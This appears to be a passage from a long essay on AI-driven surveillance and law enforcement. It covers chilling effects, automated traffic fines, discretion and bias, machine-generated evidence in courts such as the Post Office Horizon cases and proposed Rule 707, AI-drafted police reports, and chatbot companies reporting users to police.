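These explanations lead to different predictions about AI. A keyword filter reacts to "bomb" in a threat, a history essay or a film review, but misses a threat that uses none of its keywords. An AI system that reads meaning can tell these cases apart, although it still makes mistakes. The table extends each explanation to both kinds of software. None of the studies above tested these predictions.

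| Why people hold back | Under a keyword filter | Under AI that reads meaning | What should reduce the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of legal harm | They avoid suspicious words | They relax if they trust the AI to recognise innocent intent, but otherwise drop the whole topic | Clear rules and few false accusations |
| Loss of privacy | They avoid obviously sensitive terms | They also withhold details from which the AI could infer an illness, a pregnancy or a debt | Keeping no record |
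| Conformity | They choose more acceptable words | They keep talking but express more conventional views | Less monitoring |

Better accuracy would make people less likely to give up lawful conduct only if they mainly fear punishment. An AI system that never made a false accusation would still detect that someone was depressed or looking for an abortion, and its accuracy might make them more reluctant to discuss it. A company that reports only its false positive rate has therefore not shown that its monitoring doesn't deter lawful conversations.

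Counting the topics people discuss would also miss some of the effect, because people who conform may talk about politics as often as before but express blander opinions. Researchers would have to compare the opinions as well as the topics.

In a book on chilling effects, Penney identifies four conditions that increase them: people know they are being observed, they are unsure of the rules or of what happens to their data, the threat is personal, and the observer has power over them. Chen (2026), who reviews the book in *Book review*, says that personal threats have the largest effect and criticises the book's heavy focus on the United States.

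One reason to expect AI monitoring to chill people more than the programs Snowden exposed is that it can pay close attention to each person. Sceptics had long argued that mass digital surveillance would matter little because it isn't directed at anyone in particular, unlike a police car parked at the roadside. Individual attention used to be expensive. Marthews and Tucker note in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* that even East Germany kept dossiers on only a little more than a third of its people. An AI system can read everyone's messages closely at little cost.

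People get used to software that reads what they write, as they have with spam filters. Raveendhran and Fast found that people also accept tracking by technology alone more readily than tracking by humans. Whether people give up lawful conduct may therefore depend largely on whether they think the machine will report to a person.

### Protests, unions and chatbots

Facial recognition makes protesting a much more personal risk, because it can be used to identify and list individuals in a crowd. The threat of being listed may deter people even if no list exists. Penney told Hendrix that American immigration agents have told protesters that they are now in a database, which leaves them to wonder what that means for them. We can't tell from this anecdote how many people stayed at home. Comparing turnout with and without cameras could mislead, since police are more likely to bring cameras to protests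 they expect to be large or disorderly. A better first test would be to randomly vary whether invitations to a lawful protest mention facial recognition, then record who attends.

Workers who want to form a union face all four of Penney's conditions. They know their employer monitors their messages, they may not know what the software looks for, their accounts carry their names, and the employer can dismiss them. If they talked less about unions on company systems, that would still not prove a chilling effect, because sensible organisers would move the conversation to their own phones. Researchers would have to ask workers privately about conversations in both places and find out whether the move to phones excluded anyone.

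With chatbots, the most serious worry is that people will stop asking for help. Penney cites research by Sarah Brayne, which found that some people who have been through the criminal justice system avoid social services or counsellors because they fear their record will follow them there. A chatbot user who knows that [the company may refer conversations to the police] might similarly avoid asking about violent thoughts, drug use or a possible crime.

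A chatbot company could measure this with Penney's method by counting conversations about suicide, drugs and criminal law in the months before and after it announced a referral policy, and comparing them with conversations about topics that carry no risk, such as cooking. An outside researcher should choose the topics in advance, since the company has an interest in finding no effect. If a million users a year would otherwise ask about suicidal thoughts and the policy deterred 5% of them, 50,000 people a year would not ask. The harm would depend on whether they spoke to a doctor, a friend or nobody instead, which the company could not tell from its records.

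## Whether every breach of a rule should be punished

Even a machine that never accused an innocent person should not punish every breach of every rule, because no legislature can foresee all the situations in which breaking a rule is the right thing to do. The other arguments against perfect enforcement are weaker, because most are reasons to rewrite a particular law or to limit what the state records. The usual alternative, letting officers decide whom to let off, also has a serious flaw, because officers let some groups off more often than others.

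### A speed limit turned into code

Speed limits seem easy to enforce automatically, since a car is either over the limit or it isn't. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues asked 52 programmers to each write a program that issued mock speeding tickets. Each programmer received the speeds of a commuter's car during an hour-long drive, along with the speed limits for the route. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point and had two weeks for the task.

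The researchers told one group to enforce the letter of the law and another to enforce its intent. A third group heard a briefing and worked from a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked.

For the same drive, some programs issued no tickets and others issued one for every speed reading above the limit, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog. Hartzog and colleagues later wrote that a typical driver could receive more than 500 tickets in an hour on a route where the police had at most two cars on any day. If the Prius used for the drive took a reading every second, 500 tickets would represent just over eight minutes of speeding.

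The strict programs weren't malfunctioning. An officer with a radar gun takes one reading and stops the car, so nobody had needed to decide whether a minute at 33 mph in a 30 mph zone was one offence or sixty. Even with its cruise control set to exactly the speed limit, the Prius went over the limit on hills, so a program with no tolerance would have fined a driver who was trying to obey.

The researchers then asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that all of them said no except one, who would agree if she could write in a secret exception for herself.

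The range from zero to 500 partly reflects the different instructions, so it exaggerates how much programmers given the same instructions would disagree. A real agency would also write one specification and test it, but someone would still have to choose how to count offences and how much speeding to ignore. The researchers want a standards body to guide those choices and the public to be able to inspect the code.

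### Laws written for patchy enforcement

Hartzog and colleagues think legislators wrote many laws expecting enforcement to be expensive and therefore incomplete. They offer little direct evidence of this, but the size of many penalties makes more sense if it is true. If a machine raises the chance of punishment from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, a $300 fine costs an offender 500 times as much on average, even though nobody has voted for a harsher law. To keep the average cost the same, the legislature would have to cut the fine to 60 cents.

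Supporters of wide use can reply that the legislature should fix the law, for example by lowering the fine, counting a continuous stretch of speeding as one offence, or publishing a tolerance. Some authorities have done this. American camera fines are usually lower than those issued by officers, and police guidance in England and Wales generally starts penalties at 10% plus 2 mph over the limit, which is 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. Queensland, however, began issuing camera fines for phone use at A$1,033 each. An agency may install cameras much faster than a legislature revises the penalties, so the revision should come first.

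The old level of punishment may also have been too low. Morse (2019), in *Government-to-Robot Enforcement*, points out that patchy enforcement leaves other people to bear the harm from illegal pollution or unpaid taxes. In Morse's main example, timekeeping software deducts two 15-minute breaks a day from workers' hours, although they routinely work through them. At $10 an hour and 200 working days a year, each worker loses $1,000 a year. Ten million such workers would lose $10 billion a year, and few would sue.

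Morse considers letting the government claim the whole sum from the software's maker, which would then charge employers more for software that breaks the law. She presents this as a thought experiment, not a recommendation. Workers would lose some control over their own claims, courts might come to favour the government's reading of the law, and employers who didn't use such software would escape. But the example is a good argument against treating missed offences as a form of mercy, because leniency towards these employers would come out of their workers' pay.

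### Cases nobody foresaw

Better penalties don't help when following a rule leads to the wrong result. Since 1958, legal philosophers have argued about a rule that bans vehicles from a park, and whether it applies to a truck placed there as a war memorial. *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (2020) explains that, on one view, the ban doesn't cover the truck because it poses less risk than ordinary traffic. A camera that recognised trucks perfectly would still flag the memorial, even though on this view it is allowed.

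Adding exceptions to a rule for memorials, ambulances and so on may still leave close cases unsettled. Football's handball rule grew from 11 words to 121 after video review arrived, yet referees still apply it inconsistently, according to Econlib's *Peace on Earth Goodwill Towards Refs*, which discusses an argument by the writer Daisy Christodoulou. Christodoulou argues that handball is a matter of degree, but the rule treats it as yes or no. If so, making the rule even longer would not settle the close cases.

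*Sporting Chances* (Jones and Levy, 2018) describes strong resistance to automated officials in sport, even though sport should be an easy place to automate enforcement. Its rules are well established, and everyone knows that referees make mistakes.

Programmers also have to translate the exceptions into code. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) watched 15 teams turn part of the US bankruptcy code into a tool that tells people how the law applies to them. Nine teams had only computer scientists, while the other six each paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. Even with a legal expert on the team, most of the tools gave incorrect advice and made the law seem stricter than it is, and the participants didn't notice the errors.

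A government department could do better than these students, who had little time, but Escher and colleagues argue that many real projects also have short deadlines and staff without training in both fields. The direction of the errors is worrying because, if mistakes in translation tend to make the law harsher, programmers are most likely to leave out its exceptions.

Writing the law in code from the start would remove the need to translate it, but legislators could still fail to foresee what their rules imply. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024) finds that numerical rules in European traffic law can have absurd mathematical consequences, some of which legislators could also have missed in code. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) identifies another drawback. If the program is itself the law, a driver can no longer argue that it misapplied the law, only that the law is wrong.

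### A parent speeding to hospital

Suppose a child is struggling to breathe at two in the morning, and a parent drives four miles to the hospital at 45 mph in a 30 mph zone. Speeding cuts the trip from 8 minutes to 5 minutes 20 seconds.

**Strict code.** The car is over the limit for 320 seconds. A program that charges $100 for every second over the limit would fine the parent $32,000, while one that counts the trip as a single offence would fine them $100. Neither program takes the child into account.

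The legislature might add an exception that cancels the fine if the car reaches an emergency department and the hospital admits a patient within 15 minutes. That would help this parent, but not one whose child recovers on the way or one who drives to meet an ambulance. It would also give the traffic agency access to hospital records, which might make some people reluctant to seek care. A simpler exception for any car that drives to a hospital would protect privacy better, but it would also excuse a nurse who was late for work.

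An officer can see the child and might escort the car or call an ambulance. But stopping the car could easily take more time than the parent saved, and the officer might not believe the explanation.

A camera has an advantage over the officer here because it doesn't stop the car, so the parent can get to the hospital and explain later to someone who can cancel the fine. Most of the objections to AI camera fines that Greek police had accepted by June 2026 involved medical emergencies, so this arrangement can work, but only for people who manage to appeal.

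That person would still have to decide whether saving 2 minutes 40 seconds justified driving at 45 mph instead of 30. American criminal law often excuses someone who broke the law to prevent a more serious harm, but a pedestrian is much less likely to survive being hit at the higher speed. The decision would depend on how ill the child was, how empty the streets were and whether an ambulance was close.

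A car that couldn't exceed the speed limit would be worse for the parent than any of these arrangements, because nobody could give back the lost time. When presenting the experiment, Hartzog similarly called perfect prevention more problematic than perfect enforcement.

### Who benefits from leniency

Opponents of perfect enforcement value an officer's discretion, but officers don't use it equally for everyone. In *A Few Bad Apples?* (2021), Felipe Goncalves and Steven Mello studied speeding tickets from the Florida Highway Patrol. Florida's fine jumps at 10 mph over the limit, and officers often record 9 mph over to spare a driver the higher fine. Minority drivers were less likely than white drivers to receive this discount, and the researchers estimate that 42% of officers discriminated. This evidence is unusually direct because a strict program would abolish the discount.

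In *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops* (PNAS, 2024), Wenfei Xu and colleagues compared speed-camera tickets with police stops in Chicago, using location data from mobile phones to estimate who drives on the city's streets. They estimate that on a street where half the drivers are Black, Black drivers receive about 54% of the speed-camera tickets but account for about 70% of police stops.

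The comparison is strong evidence that cameras select drivers more evenly than police do, though it doesn't isolate officers' bias, since police also stop cars for broken lights or expired plates and patrol some districts more heavily. Hartzog and colleagues also acknowledge the problem. They cite law professor Elizabeth Joh, who argues that repeated stops of minority drivers alienate whole communities, and that widespread automation could change policing dramatically by removing the pretext for many searches.

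Chicago's cameras still cost some neighbourhoods much more than others. Emily Hopkins and Melissa Sanchez of ProPublica reported in 2022 that, between 2015 and 2019, households in mostly Black and mostly Latino ZIP codes received camera tickets at about twice the rate of those in mostly white ones. Both findings can be true because Xu and colleagues compared ticketed drivers with other drivers on the same street, while ProPublica compared households across the city. Even if a camera treats all passing drivers alike, one neighbourhood may receive more tickets because its residents drive more or because its wide, straight roads encourage speeding.

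A city can respond by redesigning those roads, moving cameras or scaling fines to income. Thousands of roadside decisions to let someone go are much harder to correct, since they often leave no record.

A city could also keep leniency but hide the driver's identity from the person who grants it. In Modesto, California, one police officer reviewed about 40 red-light cases each morning and dismissed about 20% of them, giving drivers the benefit of the doubt. But he also compared each driver's face with licence records, so he knew whom he was forgiving. A second reviewer could judge the circumstances without seeing the driver's face, name or address, much as the first reviewers of phone-camera images in Britain don't see the number plate.

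### Breaches that lead to better laws

Some laws are unjust, and people may discover this partly by breaking them. Many Americans smoked cannabis illegally for decades before their states legalised it, so voters could see how it affected people they knew. A state that had punished every user might have kept the ban much longer. Christina Mulligan, a legal scholar, argued in 2008 that perfect enforcement would make it harder to build momentum for changing unjust laws.

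Punishing every breach could also help get bad laws repealed. Ulysses Grant said in his first inaugural address as US president, in 1869, that nothing does this as effectively as strict enforcement. A legislator might soon stop supporting a ban on cannabis if their own children were punished every time they smoked it. Repeal is more likely when enforcement affects powerful people than when it falls mainly on the poor, on immigrants or on an unpopular minority.

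Ontario's experience suggests that voters may also oppose the enforcement of a law instead of the law itself. After speed cameras led to fines for large numbers of ordinary drivers, the province banned the cameras but kept the speed limits. A rule is also not necessarily bad because many people break it. Speeding is very common, and it contributes to thousands of deaths a year in the United States.

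Hartzog and colleagues also worry about civil disobedience, citing Thoreau, Gandhi and Martin Luther King. But King thought that people who break an unjust law should do so openly and accept the penalty, and the arrests of protesters helped to win public support. A machine that punished every protester afterwards would not have ended that kind of protest, though one that prevented them from sitting at a segregated lunch counter might have. Their concern therefore applies much more to systems that block the act itself, such as upload filters and locked doors, than to fines.

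### A state able to punish everything

A government can inherit a surveillance system from a much better government. Before the Second World War, Dutch municipalities kept careful population registers that recorded each resident's religion, and the German occupiers used them to find Jews. The registers could have this catastrophic result even if the officials who designed them had no bad intentions.

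An existing network of cameras and databases saves a tyrannical government years of work and may give people no time to resist or escape, even if that government would probably have built its own system anyway. The danger also comes more from what the state can detect and store than from whether it punishes every offence.

Hartzog and colleagues propose that when a government automates one stage of enforcement (surveillance, analysis or action), it should preserve human involvement and inefficiency at another. This principle leaves room for selective punishment, because a state could satisfy it by detecting every offence automatically and letting officials choose which ones to punish. If every driver breaks some rule each week, an official could fine a critical journalist for 50 recorded breaches and ignore everyone else's. Punishing every breach would at least subject officials to the same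 fines as the journalist.

It would be safer to limit detection, so that the state never collects the records. An Iowa City ordinance did this by banning automatic traffic surveillance unless an officer was at the scene, witnessed the offence and personally issued the ticket. Such a ban gives up nearly all the benefits of cameras, including any lives they save. A rule that kept more of those benefits would let cameras detect only the breaches that the state intends to punish, such as speeds above a published tolerance, and delete everything else at once.

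### Laws tailored to each driver

Some scholars expect machines to solve the problem of unforeseen cases by replacing general rules with personal instructions. Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett called these "microdirectives" in 2017. The legislature would set a goal, such as safe and uninterrupted traffic, and a machine would work out what each person must do to achieve it. In their example, a driver with twelve years of experience gets a limit of 51.2 mph on a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 p.m. The parent in the hospital example might get a higher limit for five minutes and so would not be speeding.

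In *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, Günther (2026) calls both perfect laws and perfect compliance false ideals. One of his objections is that laws tailored to each person isolate people. Two drivers with the same 50 mph limit can discuss whether it is fair and campaign together to change it. If one has a limit of 46 and the other 53, neither knows the other's limit, while the state knows both. Günther also argues that power would shift from the legislature to the executive, which deals with individual cases.

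Penney and Schneier (2023) warn in *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement* that the directives could become so numerous, and the system behind them so complex, that an accused person couldn't understand the law well enough to challenge it. A court would also struggle to tell whether the system treated similar people alike. Publishing the method and letting independent researchers test it on fictional drivers would help with both problems, though most drivers would have to trust the researchers.

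Günther's other main worry is that people who only follow instructions will lose the ability to judge for themselves what is right. He offers no measurements of this. The closest supporting evidence is that hand-washing fell after some hospital units stopped monitoring individuals, but the fall may have had other causes. Günther treats the use of such technology as a question of degree, and accepts that it would be hard to object to the aims of a device that stops a drunk driver from starting a car.

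### Language models that judge excuses

When Hartzog and colleagues wrote in 2015, programmers had to decide in advance how a system would respond to every situation. A language model can now read a parent's explanation, compare it with a hospital letter and the time of night, and recommend cancelling the fine, even if no programmer anticipated cases involving sick children. This greatly weakens the objection that rules cannot foresee every case.

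However, a model can understand an excuse and still not give it the right weight. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to American federal judges. GPT-4o followed precedent closely and paid little attention to how sympathetic the defendant was, which did influence the judges. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might behave differently.

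Models can also be biased. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) asked several older models to decide hypothetical criminal cases in which the only evidence was something the defendant had said. The models convicted about 69% of defendants who spoke African American English and 62% of those who spoke standard American English. A driver's written excuse could trigger the same bias even if the agency removed the driver's name and photograph.

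Using a model to enforce traffic rules moves discretion from thousands of officers to the company that trains the model and the agency that writes its instructions. One sentence in those instructions that nobody outside the agency has read might then result in every driver in the country getting too little leniency for a medical emergency.

But a model is much easier to test than an officer. Researchers could send it the same excuse 1,000 times, changing only the dialect or the neighbourhood, and measure how often it accepts the excuse. The agency could publish the instructions and a set of sample decisions so that legislators could debate whether they are too lenient. The agency should expect drivers to learn which excuses work and to have chatbots write them, so it would have to check some supporting documents.

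A cautious agency could start by allowing the model only to cancel fines or pass cases to a person. The model's mistakes would then let some guilty drivers go, but wouldn't punish anyone the existing system would have spared.

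## How courts test evidence produced by machines

Courts test human witnesses much more thoroughly than the software behind a machine's report. A witness has to take an oath and answer the other side's questions, but a court may admit a computer record with little more than testimony that it came from the right computer. This difference helped prosecutors in England and Wales convict hundreds of innocent people of stealing from the Post Office. American judges have been working on a rule for AI evidence since 2023 but haven't adopted one.

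### Why machines escape cross-examination

Suppose a woman tells the police that she saw her neighbour climb out of a window with somebody's television. If she testifies at his trial, she has to swear to tell the truth, and she can go to prison if she lies. The defence can cross-examine her, asking how dark it was and whether she and the neighbour had quarrelled. If she doesn't testify, the hearsay rule generally prevents a police officer from repeating her story as proof that he did it. The rule has many exceptions, but its basic purpose is to let the accused question whoever made the accusation.

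Software cannot take an oath or answer questions, and American courts usually hold that its output isn't hearsay, because only a person can make a hearsay statement. Andrea Roth's *Machine Testimony* (2017) gives the example of Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado, whom border officers arrested in 2003 for re-entering the United States after deportation. He said he had still been in Mexico. An officer had typed her GPS coordinates into Google Earth, which placed a labelled marker north of the border. An appeals court said the marker would have been "classic hearsay" if a person had placed it. Because a program placed it, the court treated it like physical evidence, which prosecutors only have to authenticate by showing that it is what they claim.

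Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, writes that no American rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit (abstract reproduced in Solum 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*). Bellin would treat statements by AI as hearsay, which courts would exclude unless an exception applied. That seems right for a chatbot's opinion about guilt, but it would help less with a breath test. Excluding the result could throw away good evidence, while an exception might admit it without telling the jury anything about how the device works.

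### How a machine can mislead a jury

Evidence scholars traditionally worry that a witness may lie, speak ambiguously, forget or misperceive. Roth argues that machines have comparable faults, which she calls "black box dangers". The table matches these dangers to the human faults and gives an example of each.

| Human danger | Closest machine danger | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | The design produces a false report | Volkswagen's software made its diesel cars seem cleaner during emissions tests |
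| Ambiguity | The output is imprecise or easy to misread | A face-matching program prints "0.9", and a juror takes this for a 90% chance of guilt |
| Misperception | The program analyses the event wrongly | A camera's classifier mistakes a wallet for a phone |

Machines don't forget as people do, although a system that deletes its records creates a similar problem for anyone who wants to check them.

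Roth argues that technicians who run the machines often just read out a result they can't explain, so cross-examining them may look like scrutiny but leave the real source of the claim untested. Questioning the programmer may not be enough either, because the result also depends on the data and on how someone operated the machine.

Roth therefore proposes tests at several stages. Developers and agencies would test the software before using it, and follow fixed procedures when operating it. Before trial, the defence could run the machine with different inputs, much as a lawyer puts hypothetical questions to an expert. The defence could also see the machine's earlier outputs and, where necessary, its source code (the instructions programmers wrote). The judge would then check that the method was reliable, and in some cases warn the jury about its weaknesses or require other evidence of guilt.

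Roth doesn't want a general ban on risky machine evidence, partly because courts turned to machines to avoid the failings of human witnesses. Access to a machine is often more useful than excluding its evidence. In one homicide case, two programs produced opposite conclusions from the same DNA data, according to the Santa Fe Institute. A jury that heard only one result would have had no reason to suspect that the choice of program mattered.

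### The Post Office Horizon prosecutions

Horizon was Fujitsu's accounting software for British post offices. Subpostmasters, the mostly self-employed people who ran local branches, had to make up any shortfall it reported. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts convicted more than 900 of them of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on the basis of Horizon's figures. In the previous 11 years there had been 90 such convictions.

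Prosecutors benefited from a presumption that computers work properly. Its classic wording, which the legal writer David Allen Green (2023) quotes in *Computer says guilty*, is that courts presume "mechanical instruments were in order at the material time" unless there is evidence to the contrary. In principle, a defendant can easily rebut it. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* explains that the defendant needs to meet only a low threshold, after which the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the computer was reliable.

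In practice, a subpostmaster could rarely meet even a low threshold. Suppose Horizon showed a branch was £20,000 short, and the subpostmaster knew that nobody had taken any money. To challenge the figure, they needed some evidence of a fault. But the records of Horizon's faults belonged to Fujitsu and the Post Office, and the Post Office was often also the prosecutor. Without those records, the defendant had only their own testimony. *Presumption that computers are reliable*, a briefing hosted by City, University of London, calls the challenge frequently "insurmountable" where a substantial institution runs the system.

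Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, asked repeatedly for more of Horizon's data before her trial in 2010. The court let the trial go ahead, and the jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000. She was pregnant when the judge sent her to prison for 15 months. The Court of Appeal overturned her conviction in 2021.

A civil case was the turning point. Hundreds of subpostmasters shared the cost of lawyers and experts and obtained internal records of Horizon's known errors. In December 2019 the judge concluded that software errors could have caused apparent shortfalls in branch accounts (*The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, Bentham's Gaze). In 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of the remaining convictions by statute.

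#### Would the old rule have prevented it?

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence in a criminal case to show that the computer was working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing it and thought that presuming computers to be working properly, unless there was evidence otherwise, would be fair. Parliament passed the repeal in 1999, and it took effect in 2000, as the Post Office was rolling out its Horizon accounting system to branches across the country.

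Section 69 was a weak safeguard and might not have saved the subpostmasters. In 1993 the House of Lords accepted a store detective's testimony that a shop's tills were working. A Post Office investigator could probably have given similar testimony about Horizon, and would have sounded convincing because the system worked most of the time. Subpostmasters mainly needed the records of Horizon's faults. The Post Office already had a duty to disclose evidence that might help the defence, but it repeatedly failed to do so.

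The presumption made this failure much more harmful, because missing evidence of a fault counted in the prosecution's favour. Reversing the burden would give prosecutors a reason to find and hand over such records. But the Ministry of Justice has warned that having to prove every device worked could affect how quickly courts finish cases, according to Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*. A sensible compromise would keep the presumption for simple, regularly calibrated devices and require prosecutors to disclose known faults, changes and user complaints for complex software.

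The government began a 12-week call for evidence in January 2025, and the justice minister, Sarah Sackman, criticised a "no questions asked" approach to digital evidence, Computer Weekly reported. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* called for urgent reform after the consultation. The government does not appear to have announced a replacement for the presumption since, so English courts still start from it in late 2026.

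### Traffic cameras and breath tests in American courts

California's Supreme Court considered evidence from red-light cameras in *People v. Goldsmith* (2014). Carmen Goldsmith objected that the only witness against her was a police investigator, who didn't work for the company that operated the camera. The court held that the images and the data printed on them weren't hearsay, and that the prosecution didn't need to call one of the company's technicians. State law also presumes that a printout faithfully reproduces what the computer stored. That presumption is much narrower than the English one, because it doesn't cover whether the stored data was correct.

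That may be fair for a red-light offence, since the driver can examine the photographs and see where the car was. But a breath test produces only a number, and checking it requires examining the device, so defence lawyers in drunk-driving cases have often asked for the device's source code.

In *State v. Chun* (2008), New Jersey's Supreme Court considered the reliability of the Alcotest, a widely used breath-testing device. Experts reviewed the source code and found an error that could produce a wrong result when a driver had to give a third breath sample. The court still accepted the device as generally reliable, but it required a correction and set conditions on the use of the results. The review exposed a fault that a driver could not have found from a printout, and it gave the state better grounds for relying on the other tests.

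In *State v. Underdahl* (2009), the Minnesota Supreme Court considered two drivers' requests for the source code of another breath-testing device. It granted the request of the driver who had submitted a computer scientist's explanation of how the code might reveal errors, and rejected the other because it came with no such explanation. Requiring an explanation prevents pointless requests, but a defendant may have to pay an expert before learning whether there are any errors to find.

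Companies often object to disclosing their source code, saying it is a trade secret. A court can protect the secret by letting the defence's expert read the code under a confidentiality order, as a New Jersey appeals court did for DNA software in 2021. Trade secrecy is a poor reason to convict someone without letting anybody on their side examine the code.

### Proposed Rule 707

Under Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, expert testimony must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts, use reliable methods and apply them reliably to the case. The same tests apply if the expert relied on AI. But the judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) explains that a lawyer may be able to avoid these tests by calling a witness who merely "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program and does not know how it works.

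The committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. Machine-generated evidence that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person would have to pass the four tests of Rule 702, even without an expert witness. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

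Some critics thought the rule premature because courts had seen few such cases. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the New York City Bar Association disagreed and told the committee that the problem already existed, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad a term. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which opposed the draft, argued that the rule would encourage lawyers to introduce unreliable evidence, because a formal route for AI evidence without an expert would make it seem acceptable. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Roth replied in a comment letter that "the status quo already allows this". This is persuasive, since a court that applies some test to such evidence is likely to exclude more of it than one that applies none.

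The committee's revised draft meets several of the objections. It covers only AI, requires advance notice to the other side and ordinarily calls for an expert to explain how the system produced its output. In exceptional cases, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies. Under a draft note, judges would consider whether anyone has tested the system in similar conditions, whether independent evaluators can get access to it, and which records it keeps or deletes. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually exclude the result unless an expert can show from testing that the error rate is low.

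But the draft rule applies only to AI, which it defines as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. That definition probably wouldn't include accounting software like Horizon, the program behind Britain's worst computer-evidence scandal.

The rule would also have little effect on most camera fines. State courts hear those cases, and their evidence rules often resemble the federal ones but don't have to follow them. And where an officer relies on a photograph of a phone, the prosecution can use the photograph without mentioning the classifier that selected it. The rule would matter more if the only evidence were a program's conclusion that two faces matched or that a driver seemed drunk.

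In May 2026 the committee decided to consult technical experts before sending the revised rule out for comment. The federal judiciary's *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026) that August did not include it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that any version is more than three years from taking effect. By early November officials were moving towards shelving the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

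### Police reports drafted by AI

AI can also shape what a human witness says. Draft One, from the police-equipment company Axon, uses OpenAI's technology to turn an officer's body-camera audio into a written narrative. The officer is supposed to correct the draft, add anything missing and approve it. Prosecutors use police reports to decide whether to bring charges, and officers often reread them before testifying months later.

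Because the program works from audio, it misses anything that nobody mentions. If a suspect silently drops a knife, the officer has to remember to add it. Anchorage's police stopped using the program after a trial period because it didn't save time, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group.

Axon has advertised that its AI tool cuts report-writing time by 82%, based on a testimonial from one police department. Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) tested the claim in *No man's hand*, a randomised trial with 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, and found that the tool did not make them faster. The trial is much better evidence than the advertised figure, which came from officers' own estimates, according to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* But the trial covered only one department and an early version of the tool, and newer models may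 do better.

There is less evidence about accuracy. In a later study that Adams co-wrote, 92 senior officers read 80 reports, including 20 from Draft One, and did no better than chance at identifying the AI drafts, according to the ACLU. They also rated the reports for accuracy, but someone who only reads a report can judge only how accurate it sounds. A proper test would compare each factual statement with the body-camera video and count the errors and omissions.

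Draft One also makes it harder to cross-examine the officer. Suppose a suspect says "I didn't hit him", the program writes "I did hit him", and the officer signs the report without noticing. The defence can play the recording, but the officer can blame the software. It then matters whether the mistake was in the AI's draft or the officer added it. An EFF investigation found that Draft One's design obscures who wrote which part. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, have told officers not to use such tools for now.

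Utah was the first state to require police to disclose the use of AI in a report, and California became the second in October 2025, according to Kiowa County Press' *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate emerging practice*. California's law took effect in January 2026 and requires every page of such a report to identify the program and state that AI wrote some or all of the report. LCW's *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* explains that the officer must sign a statement that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true, and that the agency must keep the AI's drafts.

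Keeping the drafts is the most useful of these requirements because a defence lawyer can then compare the recording, the AI's version and the officer's changes. A notice on every page only warns the lawyer that something may be wrong.

### What a defendant needs to contest an AI flag

Welton (2024) disputes judges' claims that confronting a machine is impossible or impractical, and argues that the most useful form of confrontation depends on the kind of machine. For a phone-detection camera, the original image may be enough. If the flag is only a score or the image is unclear, the defendant needs to know much more about the software.

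The logs should include the data the system received, the score it gave, the threshold applied, what the human reviewer did, and any faults or later changes to the data. In the Horizon cases, records like these were probably more useful than the source code, because they could connect a known fault to a particular branch. Source code is also less useful for understanding a modern classifier, whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers it learned from training data.

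The defendant also needs to know the exact version of the software. The fault in England's motorway cameras came from an upgrade, so testing the earlier version would not have revealed it. An agency that regularly retrains its model should keep a copy of each version for as long as someone can challenge a penalty based on it.

Error rates are useful only if the tests were large and realistic. If a vendor tests a system on *n* innocent cases and gets no false positives, the true false positive rate could still be as high as roughly:

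3 ÷ *n*

If a system flags none of the 1,000 innocent drivers in a test, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), or 3,000 false flags for every million innocent drivers. Even a much larger test may not help someone photographed at night in the rain if the vendor ran it on sunny afternoons. A court should also tell jurors that a 0.3% false positive rate doesn't mean a 99.7% chance that the defendant is guilty.

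The defence should be able to run the system itself. An expert could submit the original image several times, brighten it slightly, or photograph the driver holding a wallet in the same position. If the system flags the wallet as a phone, the jury learns that it can make that mistake in circumstances like the driver's, which a general error rate would not show.

Few people will pay for an expert to contest a $100 fine. For minor penalties, an independent laboratory could test each version of a system once and publish the results, much as New Jersey's review of one breath-testing device served thousands of drivers. Someone who faces prison should be able to test the system on the evidence in their own case, and the state should pay if they can't afford it.

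## When AI companies report their users to the police

OpenAI and Anthropic scan conversations with their chatbots for threats and report a small number of users to the police. American law allows these reports but doesn't require them, so each company decides how serious a threat must be before it reports the user. OpenAI decided in 2025 not to report a user who killed eight people the following February. It has since loosened its criteria for reporting, but it has published too little for outsiders to tell whether the change prevents violence.

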